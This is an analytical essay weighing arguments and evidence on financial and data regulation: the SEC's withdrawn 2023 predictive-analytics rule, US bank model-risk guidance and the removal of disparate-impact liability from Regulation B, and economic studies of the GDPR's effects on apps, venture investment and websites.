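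Supporters were right that existing rules left a gap for nudges aimed at self-directed customers. For advisers, opponents had the better case that the rule was redundant. By the SEC's count, more than 85% of the firms that the rule would have covered were advisers, who already had a fiduciary duty. The SEC's clearest example of harm also came from an adviser, which had advertised "no fee" automated portfolios. The SEC alleged that the firm kept extra cash in them because this guaranteed revenue to an affiliate, and the agency had brought that case under existing law.

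The SEC replied that existing law lets advisers address many conflicts by disclosing them, and that disclosure works badly for software that adapts to each user and influences them psychologically. A general notice would tell investors little, and a notice with every prompt would be too frequent to be useful. Better Markets added that retail investors tend not to read disclosures, and cited legal research on how often mandatory disclosure fails. These are good reasons to think the law is too weak, but that is different from claiming that no law applies, and the two sides often failed to address each other's arguments on this point.

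Uyeda argued that if the problem was brokers' contact with customers outside recommendations, the SEC should have written a rule for that alone. The SEC had considered this and rejected it, because customers who receive recommendations or advice would not have benefited. It also thought it odd to put stricter duties on a nudge than on a recommendation. The second reason has some merit, but the decision left the SEC defending a rule for thousands of advisers to fix a problem at brokers.

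Better Markets did have one case as evidence that the problem was real. In January 2024 Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million and change its practices to settle Massachusetts regulators' allegations that it had encouraged inexperienced investors to place risky trades. Settling allegations does not prove harm. The case also gives the rule's opponents some support, because Massachusetts used its existing securities law, although one state's action doesn't protect customers elsewhere.

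### Cost

The SEC sorted firms by the complexity of their technology and estimated what each would spend on finding and dealing with conflicts.

| | Simple technology | Complex technology |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost per firm | $11,150 | $156,100 |
| Annual cost per firm | $5,575 | $78,050 |
| Number of firms | 16,182 | 1,798 |

Those figures add up to about $461 million initially and $231 million a year, excluding policies and records. The SEC's separate paperwork estimates come to about $43,400 a year for each firm, nearly eight times what a simple firm would have spent each year addressing the conflicts themselves. This fits the opponents' complaint that much of the burden would come from documenting harmless tools.

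The American Benefits Council and five other associations (2023) wrote a letter about the SEC's economic analysis. They noted that the SEC had never estimated how many covered technologies a firm might have, and reported that one firm estimated that it had tens of thousands. The SEC allowed a complex firm 100 hours for its initial evaluation, which the associations calculated would give a firm with 30,000 technologies 12 seconds to evaluate each one.

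The arithmetic is correct, but it compares an average for 1,798 firms with one firm that may be among the largest. The SEC also allowed a lighter review for simple tools, and large banks have kept inventories of their models for years under supervisory guidance. Still, the SEC could not reliably estimate the total cost without knowing roughly how many tools firms would have to check. The joint associations exaggerated more clearly when they wrote that online brokers would have to analyse each of their hundreds of thousands of yearly code changes, because the SEC proposed new tests only for material changes, along with periodic retesting.

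The same associations predicted that the rule would operate as a "de facto ban" on technology. This looks unlikely for nudges and calculators, because a firm could test and adjust them. The SEC's own analysis partly supports the prediction for opaque models, including the large language models behind chatbots. The SEC wrote that firms using such models might be unable to identify every conflict, and so might fail to comply, unless they limited the models' use or added features that explain their outputs. It accepted that firms might give up a conflict-free technology because they could not show that it had no conflicts. It also considered exempting models trained on large datasets that a firm had no reason to think favoured its interests, but worried that firms would then avoid testing their data.

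The six associations also warned of a "devastating effect on low and middle-income investors", citing the Labor Department's 2016 rule on retirement advice. In a 2017 Deloitte study of institutions with 43% of US financial advisers, 53% of participants reported limiting or ending brokerage advice for smaller retirement accounts, which affected an estimated 10.2 million accounts. This is better evidence than most comment letters offer because it records what firms did under an actual rule. But that rule was mainly about how firms could be paid for retirement advice, so the study is limited evidence of how firms would respond to a rule about software.

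The rule never took effect, so neither the forecasts of cost and lost services nor the promised benefits were tested. The SEC wrote that the rule "could" raise investors' confidence and lower fees, but gave no figures. The six associations were right to criticise this omission, and Better Markets supplied no data of its own.

### Legal authority

The SEC relied mainly on section 211(h) of the Investment Advisers Act and a matching provision for brokers, section 15(l) of the Securities Exchange Act. Congress added both in section 913 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. They allow the SEC to restrict "certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes" that it considers contrary to the public interest and the protection of investors.

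The joint associations argued from these words that section 211(h) gives the SEC no power over private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds. More broadly, they argued that both provisions support only rules about recommendations and advice to retail customers, since section 913 was about the standard of conduct for such advice. They also argued that a rule must target conduct that is a sales practice, a conflict of interest and a compensation scheme all at once.

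A federal appeals court soon considered the first claim in another case. In August 2023 the SEC had used section 211(h) to adopt rules for advisers to private funds, and the National Association of Private Fund Managers sued. The Fifth Circuit struck down those rules in June 2024. It read section 211(h) together with the rest of section 913 and concluded that Congress wrote these provisions for retail customers and that they gave the SEC no authority over private funds.

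The court agreed with the associations about private funds and read the statute the way they had recommended. It left their other two claims unsettled because it did not need to decide whether the SEC may regulate a prompt that a broker sends to a retail customer without making a recommendation, or whether all three statutory terms must apply together. The ruling removed much of the predictive analytics proposal's legal basis for private-fund investors, and probably for institutional clients too. It did much less damage to the broker rule, which applied only to retail customers. A court might still have struck that rule down, especially after *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies later that month.

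The decision also gave opponents a reason to write again. By August 2024 the private fund managers' association and others had filed a letter on this proposal and two others, on cybersecurity and outsourcing. Better Markets (2024) responded with its own letter. The six associations had predicted that a court would "inevitably" invalidate the rule, but that prediction and their cost forecasts were never tested.

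### The advisory committee's compromise and the withdrawal

The SEC's standing Investor Advisory Committee, which includes investor advocates, academics and people from the industry, discussed a draft in December 2023 that urged the SEC to amend its existing rules instead of writing a new one (InvestmentNews, *Panel suggests SEC use existing rules to address advisor AI conflicts*, 2023). One member told the SEC that "you don't need to reinvent the wheel here".

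The SEC Investor Advisory Committee (2024) approved its recommendation on March 7, 2024, by a divided vote. According to *Investor Advisory Committee recommends scaling down SEC's predictive analytics proposal* (Powell, 2024), the majority wanted narrower definitions and more emphasis on disclosing conflicts. The dissenters objected that this moved the focus too far from neutralizing conflicts. Better Markets sided with the dissenters, arguing that firms know far more about their software than investors do and could word disclosures to their own advantage.

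Narrower definitions would have answered the strongest of the industry's objections. Moving to disclosure is harder to defend for trading apps, because customers told that an app earns money from trades will still get the alerts. A narrow rule with a strict duty, close to what Uyeda had described, would have fitted the evidence better. The SEC never published a revised text of either kind.

In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others, including those on cybersecurity and outsourcing. *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the withdrawal notice, stated that any future action would begin with a new proposal. It did not discuss the objections to any of the 14. By then Gary Gensler, the chair who had promoted the rule, had left after a change of president, and the two commissioners who had opposed it were in the majority. The comments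 may have slowed the proposal while Gensler was in office, but the election is enough to explain its withdrawal.

### After the withdrawal

With no new rule, the argument that one would be redundant now depends on how regulators use the existing rules. In two early SEC cases, the advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed in March 2024 to pay $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Fraud and advertising rules were enough to handle those claims. Neither case involved the conduct at the centre of the proposal, in which an app describes itself truthfully but steers customers toward trades that suit the firm.

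Retail brokers have moved from nudges to AI agents that can trade for a customer. In June 2026 Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to explain the agency's view of brokerage and investment advice through such agents. They wrote that agentic trading raises "serious questions" about investor protection, brokers' responsibilities, market integrity and the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

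AI agents make the recommendation test harder to apply. When a customer tells an agent to invest cautiously and the agent picks the stocks, the broker might be making recommendations, managing the account as an adviser would, or only carrying out the customer's own decision. Regulation Best Interest would apply in the first case, a fiduciary duty in the second, and neither in the third. The 2023 proposal would probably have avoided that question for agents supplied by the broker, since it covered software that "directs" investment outcomes and included trading in an investor's account. Commenters attacked the SEC's wording as broad enough to cover calculators and spreadsheets, but in this respect its breadth suited a product that hardly existed when the SEC wrote the proposal.

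The proposal would have done less about the last item on the lawmakers' list. The SEC noted in 2023 that outside companies supplying technology to brokers would not be subject to the rule, although brokers might pass some of the costs on to them. If a customer connected an independent developer's agent to a brokerage account, the broker might not have been "using" the technology, and the developer would have had no duties under the proposal.

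## Bank model guidance and the question of separate AI rules, 2021–2026

Banks had better support than the brokers in the SEC's case for arguing that AI-specific rules would be redundant. When federal agencies asked in 2021 whether AI in finance needed new guidance, bank associations could point to guidance that examiners had used for ten years and to a fair lending law from the 1970s. It was less certain that regulators would apply both to AI and keep them in place.

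### The 2011 guidance on model risk

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk that a bank's models are wrong or that staff misuse them. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. Methods for calculating credit scores and forecasting loan losses fit this definition.

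The regulators expected a bank to manage a model from design to retirement. Its developers should document the model's purpose, justify the theory and data behind it, and test it. People who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval should then validate it by checking its logic, monitoring it in use and comparing its estimates with what happened. For a credit score, they would compare predicted defaults with actual ones. The board and senior managers should set policies, keep an inventory of models and have auditors check that staff follow the policies. The regulators called the underlying principle "effective challenge," meaning that critics inside the bank need enough knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed.

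The Bank Policy Institute (2020), which represents large banks, pointed out in a letter to the government's standards agency that the 2011 text does not mention AI. But it also noted that Lael Brainard, a Federal Reserve governor, had said in 2018 that the guidance should apply to banks' AI systems. A machine-learning credit score easily fits the guidance's definition of a model. It is harder to validate than an older score, because a validator who cannot see why the model ranks applicants as it does will struggle to judge its logic.

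Two limits of the guidance mattered later. It covered only banks, so an online lender without a bank charter could ignore it unless a partner bank required compliance. It was also meant mainly to protect the bank, so a model that predicted defaults accurately but rejected more Black applicants than necessary could pass validation, and only fair lending law would address the disparity.

That law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) carries out through Regulation B. It bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and certain other characteristics. A lender that refuses credit must also tell the applicant the main reasons, or that the applicant may ask for them. Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", known as disparate-impact liability. A lending practice could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate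 if it had a discriminatory effect and the lender could not justify it. This test suits algorithms better than a test of intent does, because a model that isn't given an applicant's race can still use something that correlates with it, such as the applicant's college.

### The 2021 request and the letters

In March 2021 the three bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC), the CFPB and the credit union regulator (NCUA) asked 17 questions about AI in their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The agencies thought AI might pose three particular problems: nobody may be able to explain a model's output, a model may absorb bias from its training data, and some models keep changing after a reviewer has approved them.

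The agencies themselves leaned toward the redundancy argument. They wrote that many of AI's potential risks "are not unique to AI" and attached a list of laws and guidance that might already apply, including SR 11-7, Regulation B and the Fair Housing Act. But they conceded that it might be hard to verify that an opaque model complies with fair lending law, and they asked whether Regulation B was clear enough about the reasons a lender must give when AI makes the decision.

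The FDIC's public file on the request (2021) lists 49 submissions. Many came from banks, their associations, technology vendors and lenders such as Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers. Consumer and civil rights organisations also sent letters, including two joint letters from dozens of groups, as did members of Congress Maxine Waters and Bill Foster. Several firms, including Upstart, also met FDIC staff.

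The financial associations mostly wrote that existing rules were adequate. SIFMA (2021) wrote that firms already identify, measure and reduce many kinds of risk, and test and expand these processes as new risks emerge. But one industry letter asked the agencies to fit their expectations about explainability to the risk of each use, and to issue guidance clarifying how to manage disparate-impact risk in AI. The request for guidance is in tension with the claim that current guidance was enough, because a bank that does not know how to apply the effects test to a model gets little direction from the rule, even though the rule covers its conduct.

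Consumer groups mostly agreed that the law applied but complained that regulators were not applying it to complex models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) wrote that the growing use of AI had important fair lending implications for the whole financial market. Advocates wanted examiners to test lending models for discriminatory effects and to make lenders look for less discriminatory alternatives.

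Outsiders can hardly check that complaint, because bank examinations are confidential and the public would seldom learn whether examiners had pressed banks on biased models. One public case shows that a state could apply existing law to a lending algorithm. In July 2025, Massachusetts's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, partly over an underwriting model that used the default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The case supports the argument that AI-specific rules are redundant, but only as long as disparate impact, the legal theory the state relied on, remains valid.

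### Credit denials, home valuations and Treasury's request

The 2021 request led to no joint guidance on AI. The CFPB acted alone on the question about reasons for refusals. In a May 2022 circular, which tells enforcement agencies how the CFPB interprets the law, it stated that a lender may not use an algorithm too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A second circular, in September 2023, covered the CFPB's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons. A lender may not tick the closest reason on the list if the real reason is different. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an acceptable reason.

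For decades, the Act had required lenders to give applicants reasons, so neither circular created a duty, and lenders would still owe applicants an explanation if the CFPB withdrew both. In that sense, the circulars granted the industry's request to clarify existing law and add nothing, though many lenders had presumably hoped for a more lenient clarification. The circulars are also the best evidence in this case that a technology-neutral rule can handle a new technology.

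In 2024 six agencies adopted a rule on automated valuation models, which estimate a home's price for mortgage lenders. Congress had ordered the rule in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which called for quality controls that ensure confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest, and require random testing. The act also let the agencies add other factors, and they added compliance with nondiscrimination law. Industry commenters objected that lenders already had to obey nondiscrimination law. The agencies agreed, but replied that a separate factor would oblige firms to set up policies and controls aimed specifically at discrimination.

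The objection was therefore correct about the legal standard but left out the duty the rule added, which was to have a compliance system. The value of that duty depends on whether firms were already running such systems, and neither side measured this.

Treasury asked for comment on AI in finance in June 2024 and received about 100 letters. Financial firms again pointed to existing risk rules, and consumer advocates again raised bias and opaque credit decisions. In its December 2024 report, Treasury recommended that regulators keep looking for gaps in existing frameworks and that firms check AI uses against current law before deploying them.

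### The guidance changes in 2026

By 2025 bank lobbyists were treating SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, as a problem. The White House science office had asked which federal rules were holding back AI, and the Bank Policy Institute answered that outdated supervision, particularly SR 11-7, was ill-suited to modern AI and was delaying tools for tasks such as fraud detection, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. This weakens the argument that existing rules make AI-specific ones redundant, because commenters who cite an older rule to oppose a new one are not committed to defending the older rule later, which is often hard to see from a single docket.

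On April 17, 2026, the three bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, which they could do without a comment docket because it was guidance. The OCC also rescinded its model risk handbook and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the basic structure of development, validation and governance but loosens most of it.

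| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates | Only a "complex" method; excludes simple arithmetic, as in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no such theory behind it |
| Definition of model risk | Potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to the bank's reputation | Potential for "adverse financial consequences" |
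| Who validates | Generally people who neither develop nor use the model | The rigour of the review counts for more than the organisation chart, though critics still need "sufficient independence" |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year for each model | Varies with the model and its use |
| Size of bank | No general threshold from the Federal Reserve or the OCC | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
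| Generative and agentic AI | No mention; covered if the output is a quantitative estimate | Outside the scope |

The agencies also stated that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow the new guidance. The effect of this change is limited because the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 confirming that guidance is not binding, and they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Banks had treated SR 11-7 as more than advice. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied on it heavily.

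A machine-learning credit score remains a model under the 2026 text, because the agencies excluded only generative and agentic AI. So for the technology that most commenters had in mind in 2021, their claim about coverage is still roughly true, though the guidance now sets weaker expectations. The claim is no longer true for generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies left these out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so regulators were themselves making the prematurity argument. The exclusion may matter less than it appears to, since a chatbot's prose was never a quantitative estimate, but a language model that scores loan applications would have met the 2011 definition.

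The agencies told banks to rely on their own risk management for systems outside the guidance, and promised a request for information on AI "in the near future". *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, which the economic consultancy CRA published in July 2026, still described that request as planned.

The OCC then acted alone, publishing a framework for its examiners on November 4 and announcing it in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The name follows an October executive order that applies the term to the technology formerly called AI, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and payment agents. The framework (OCC, 2026) describes sixteen areas for examiners to consider, from human oversight to vendors, and suggests that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced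 model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC told examiners not to treat the technology as a separate category of risk and to use the framework to supplement existing practice. The OCC has thus officially adopted the redundancy argument, but it still needed sixteen components to explain how the existing categories apply. The framework is worded mostly in permissive terms such as "may" and "could", and it guides only examiners of the banks the OCC supervises.

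Opinion was split before the framework appeared. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), who formerly led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued that examiners have tools they can use now. State attorneys general instead urged Congress to act (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*), at a time when federal agencies were placing agentic AI outside their guidance.

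### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

The larger change was to fair lending. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The Bureau issued the final rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. The CFPB's page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, explains that the Bureau removed the test and "affirmatively stated" that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programs designed for disadvantaged groups. It did not change lenders' duty to give reasons for a refusal.

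GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) reports that the CFPB expected lower compliance costs and less legal exposure for lenders but had no data to quantify either. The CFPB accepted that some consumers may face reduced legal protections or greater barriers to credit. The SEC's 2023 proposal had a similar weakness.

Opponents have sued twice. In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance, another advocacy group and two firms that help lenders test for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, filed a case in Washington. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the written arguments will run until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case in October, and Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair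 Lending Protections* that they object to all three changes. Lenders follow the new text until a court decides otherwise.

How to score the 2021 letters depends partly on who is right about the statute. If the plaintiffs are right, the associations' redundancy argument was sound on coverage when they made it, and it failed five years later because an agency narrowed the older rule. If the CFPB is right, Regulation B had covered more than the Act allowed, so the coverage the associations relied on never had a proper legal basis. Consumer Finance Monitor thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB, because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. Either way, Regulation B now gives borrowers less protection from unintentional discrimination by a model than the agencies' 2021 list implied.

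The case for new rules has weaknesses too. An agency could also have repealed a 2021 AI rule in 2026, though it would have had to open a docket, as the CFPB did for Regulation B. The nondiscrimination factor in the valuation rule requires firms to comply with whatever nondiscrimination laws apply, so it covers less if those laws are narrowed. An AI rule would have protected against such changes only if the agencies had written the effects test into the rule itself.

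Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, but the Act does not cover credit cards or car loans. Federal agencies are now less likely to bring these claims. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, also stopped enforcing disparate impact in 2026. This leaves more enforcement to private plaintiffs and states.

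States can write their own disparate-impact rules, as New Jersey has. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down the New Jersey rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

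## The GDPR: predicted and measured costs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a better test of the innovation-cost argument than the SEC proposal or the 2021 bank letters. The SEC withdrew its proposal before anyone could test the cost forecasts, and the bank letters were mostly about whether old rules covered new models. The GDPR has applied since May 25, 2018, and economists have measured what happened afterwards to apps, start-ups and websites. It covers personal data in general. A firm needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use information about someone, and must let people see and correct what it holds. Regulators can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue, whichever is larger.

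### Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. A firm may still automate such decisions if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

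The word "solely" in Article 22 supports the loophole argument, because a firm could pay a clerk to approve whatever the software recommends. Courts narrowed this loophole in 2023, about five years after the law took effect. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human review of some of Uber's decisions to cut off drivers was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. The EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

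Article 22 largely carries over a provision of the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, and none of the economic studies separates the effect of Article 22 from the rest of the law. The studies can show whether a broad data law reduced innovation, but they are weak evidence about the cost of a duty to offer human review.

### What each side predicted

The 1995 directive had left each member state to write its own data protection law. When the European Commission proposed a single regulation in January 2012, it estimated that dealing with 27 national regimes cost businesses about €3 billion a year in unnecessary administration. According to its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012), one law and a "one-stop shop", in which a company answers to one national regulator, would save about €2.3 billion of that a year. Here, supporters of a new rule made the patchwork argument.

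The Commission also expected small firms to avoid much of the burden. It would require companies with more than 250 employees to appoint a data protection officer, at a total cost of €320 million a year, and would generally exempt smaller ones. But the €2.3 billion covered only administration, not the cost of redesigning a product or the revenue a firm might lose by collecting less data.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, made a similar case while the Parliament and Council were still rewriting the text. In its *Proposal for a Data Protection Regulation* (2014), BEUC predicted that businesses would gain from harmonised law and less paperwork, and that stronger protection would make consumers more confident about buying online.

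The British government disagreed with the Commission's figure and announced its own impact assessment in a statement on November 22, 2012 (Hansard, *Data Protection*, 2012). The burdens would "far outweigh" the benefits, according to the passage quoted in Hunton's *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals*.

The final law, adopted in 2016, did not include the exemption for small firms in the form the Commission had proposed. The duty to appoint a data protection officer now depends mainly on what a firm does with data, whatever its size. The 2012 forecast was therefore based partly on rules that changed before the law was adopted.

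### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

The largest estimated effect is on Google's app store. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses quarterly data on 4.1 million apps from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018. About a third of the available apps left around the time the GDPR took effect, and the entry of new apps fell by 47.2%.

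The researchers had no control group, because the GDPR covers developers anywhere who handle Europeans' data. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps made in the EU left the store, and the share in six distant countries ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The estimates therefore depend heavily on timing. As further evidence, they note that apps requesting sensitive permissions, such as location or contacts, were about twice as likely as other apps to leave within a quarter. In their 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed.

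Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google caused much of the exit by clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect. Thousands of developers are unlikely to quit on the same day, but a platform can delete apps in bulk. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR took effect, and it had already been shrinking.

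Janßen and colleagues considered whether Google's policies explained the loss of apps, but thought the timing did not fit. However, their other evidence could also be explained by Google removing apps, since it was also targeting those that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps is therefore weak.

The fall in new apps is better evidence, because entry also dropped by about half on Apple's store. Entry began falling on both stores before May 2018, which could mean that developers anticipated the law or that the market was maturing. The German survey suggests an effect smaller than a halving, but it reached only developers who were still in business.

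### Why fewer apps may not mean less welfare

Users may lose little when apps leave an app store. The apps that left accounted for about 3.3% of usage, which the researchers approximated by counting new user ratings. Apps that never appear matter more, because some of them would have become popular.

Janßen and colleagues tested whether the lost apps would have been less useful than the others by comparing the fall in the number of new apps with the fall in their usage. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, higher costs would deter only the unpromising ones, and usage would fall much less than the number of apps. The number fell by 47.2%, and usage, relative to the size of the market, fell by 45.3%. This suggests that developers could hardly predict success, so the lost apps would have been nearly as useful on average as the others.

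The researchers then estimated the loss in consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay. The loss depends on how readily users replace one app with another, which the researchers estimated at 0.361 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that apps are perfect substitutes. In their model, the share of surplus that remains is roughly the share of apps that remain, raised to the power of one minus this number. With 52.8% of apps left, that is 0.528 to the power of 0.639, or about two thirds. The full model gives a loss of 32% in the long run, once every app in the store dates from after the law. Other assumptions give much smaller losses.

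| Assumption | Long-run loss to users |
|---|---|
| 47.2% fewer apps, success unpredictable | 32% |
| A third fewer apps, success unpredictable | about 20% |
| 47.2% fewer apps, success slightly predictable | 17.5% |
| 47.2% fewer apps, substitutability of 0.75 | about 13% |

The 17.5% estimate is arguably the best of these. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, a smaller drop than for new apps overall, so developers apparently had some idea which apps would succeed.

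The researchers also compared the loss with the gain in privacy. The average app requested 1.42 sensitive permissions before the GDPR and 1.32 afterwards. Using earlier estimates of what users would pay to avoid such permissions, they valued this change at $1.13 to $11.25 per user per year, against a loss of $28.74 from having fewer apps. They warn that their dollar value for consumer surplus is unreliable. The $28.74 figure also assumes the 32% loss, and at 17.5% it would be about $16, much closer to the $11.25 upper estimate for privacy.

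There could also have been too many apps before the GDPR. A new app costs money to develop and draws some of its users from existing apps, so a developer can profit from an app that adds little overall. Janßen and colleagues calculated that entry would have been excessive if consumer surplus were less than 28% of their estimate. They cannot rule out an error that large.

### Benefits that the economic studies leave out

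The price of a permission is a narrow measure of privacy because it leaves out what companies do with data they already hold, the harm from leaks, and any value in being able to contest an automated refusal. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, notes that economic studies mainly measure markets and competition and do not test whether the law achieved its aims.

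Evidence from apps does little to back supporters' claims about those aims. Kollnig and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, found that the average app on Google's store contained trackers from about as many companies in 2020 as in 2017. About 70% of apps sent data to such companies as soon as a user first opened the app, and fewer than 10% asked for the legally required consent.

If most apps ignored the consent rule, the cost estimates reflect a law that many firms were not following. Strict enforcement would probably have cost developers more and given users more privacy.

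### Investment in start-ups

Economic theory had suggested that compliance costs would fall most heavily on new firms. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, tested this with records of technology deals from 2014 to 2019. They used a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change in the United States from the change in the EU over the same period. After the law took effect in May 2018, monthly deals for EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. First-round deals, which help new companies get started, fell by 22.7% for consumer-facing ventures and 12.4% for those selling to businesses. Their journal article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start.

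Opponents were quick to say they had been right. In November 2018, only six months after the law took effect, ITIF (2018), a Washington think tank that often opposes technology regulation, cited the first version of this study and claimed in its headline that venture capital in EU technology firms had fallen by more than 50%.

Later estimates have been fairly steady on the number of deals but not on the money involved. In 2021 the researchers reported that deals with foreign investors had fallen by 22.2% and the amount per deal by 41.9%. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written with a fourth author, estimated that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% and their amounts by 13.2%. The declines for EU investors were not statistically significant. The two papers define investors and amounts somewhat differently,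 but the gap in amounts is large enough that the early figures on money deserve little weight.

The method may also exaggerate the loss. If an American fund moved money from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, the EU figure fell and the comparison figure rose, so the method counted the same money twice. The American investors who stayed often joined deals led by Europeans. The data stop in 2019, so they cannot show whether investment recovered once investors understood the law.

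Even so, the warning that the GDPR would hurt small firms was partly right. New and data-dependent ventures lost the most investment, as opponents expected, though the size and duration of the loss are uncertain.

### Websites, advertisers and data

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tracked more than 110,000 websites from 12 months before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Sites, especially less popular ones, substantially cut their requests to outside companies, such as suppliers of advertising or visitor statistics. Every technology supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. At least at first, the GDPR therefore strengthened one of the large technology companies that many people had wanted it to check. Janßen and colleagues note that related research found that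 the reduction in outside suppliers was temporary.

Sites outside the law's reach made cuts too. Such spillovers make lost innovation hard to measure, because the GDPR affected almost any firm that researchers might use for comparison. Comparing Europe with America understates the law's effect if American firms also changed their behaviour because of it, and overstates the effect if investment moved from Europe to America.

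*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, uses records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. EU firms stored 26% less data and processed 15% less in response to the GDPR. The researchers calculated that firms behaved as if data had become 22% more expensive. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data are a small part of most firms' spending.

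That low figure should reassure the typical firm more than a start-up whose product is built on personal data. It also probably leaves out fixed costs, such as lawyers' fees and data protection officers' salaries, because the method is based on how much data firms choose to store, and fixed costs don't change that choice. In presentation slides on the same project, Jiménez Hernández cites industry surveys that put compliance costs at about €1.7 million for a small or medium-sized firm and more than €70 million for a large organisation. The €1.7 million figure cannot be typical, since most small European firms do not earn that much in a year.

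The economists Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that tracks visitors to online travel sites, and found that it could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers after the GDPR. Many who opted out had probably been deleting their cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise a browser, and so had appeared in the data as a series of different people. The company could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and advertisers valued them more. This offset part of the loss, so advertisers did not lose much value overall.

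Estimates of the effect on online shops vary. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) estimates that visits to the average shopping site had fallen 3.37% after 18 months. The systematic review cites a study by Goldberg and colleagues that found a 12% fall in pageviews and online sales in Adobe's data. Some of that fall may be activity that sites could no longer record, because visitors who refuse tracking can still buy things.

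### Whether the promised savings and single enforcement arrived

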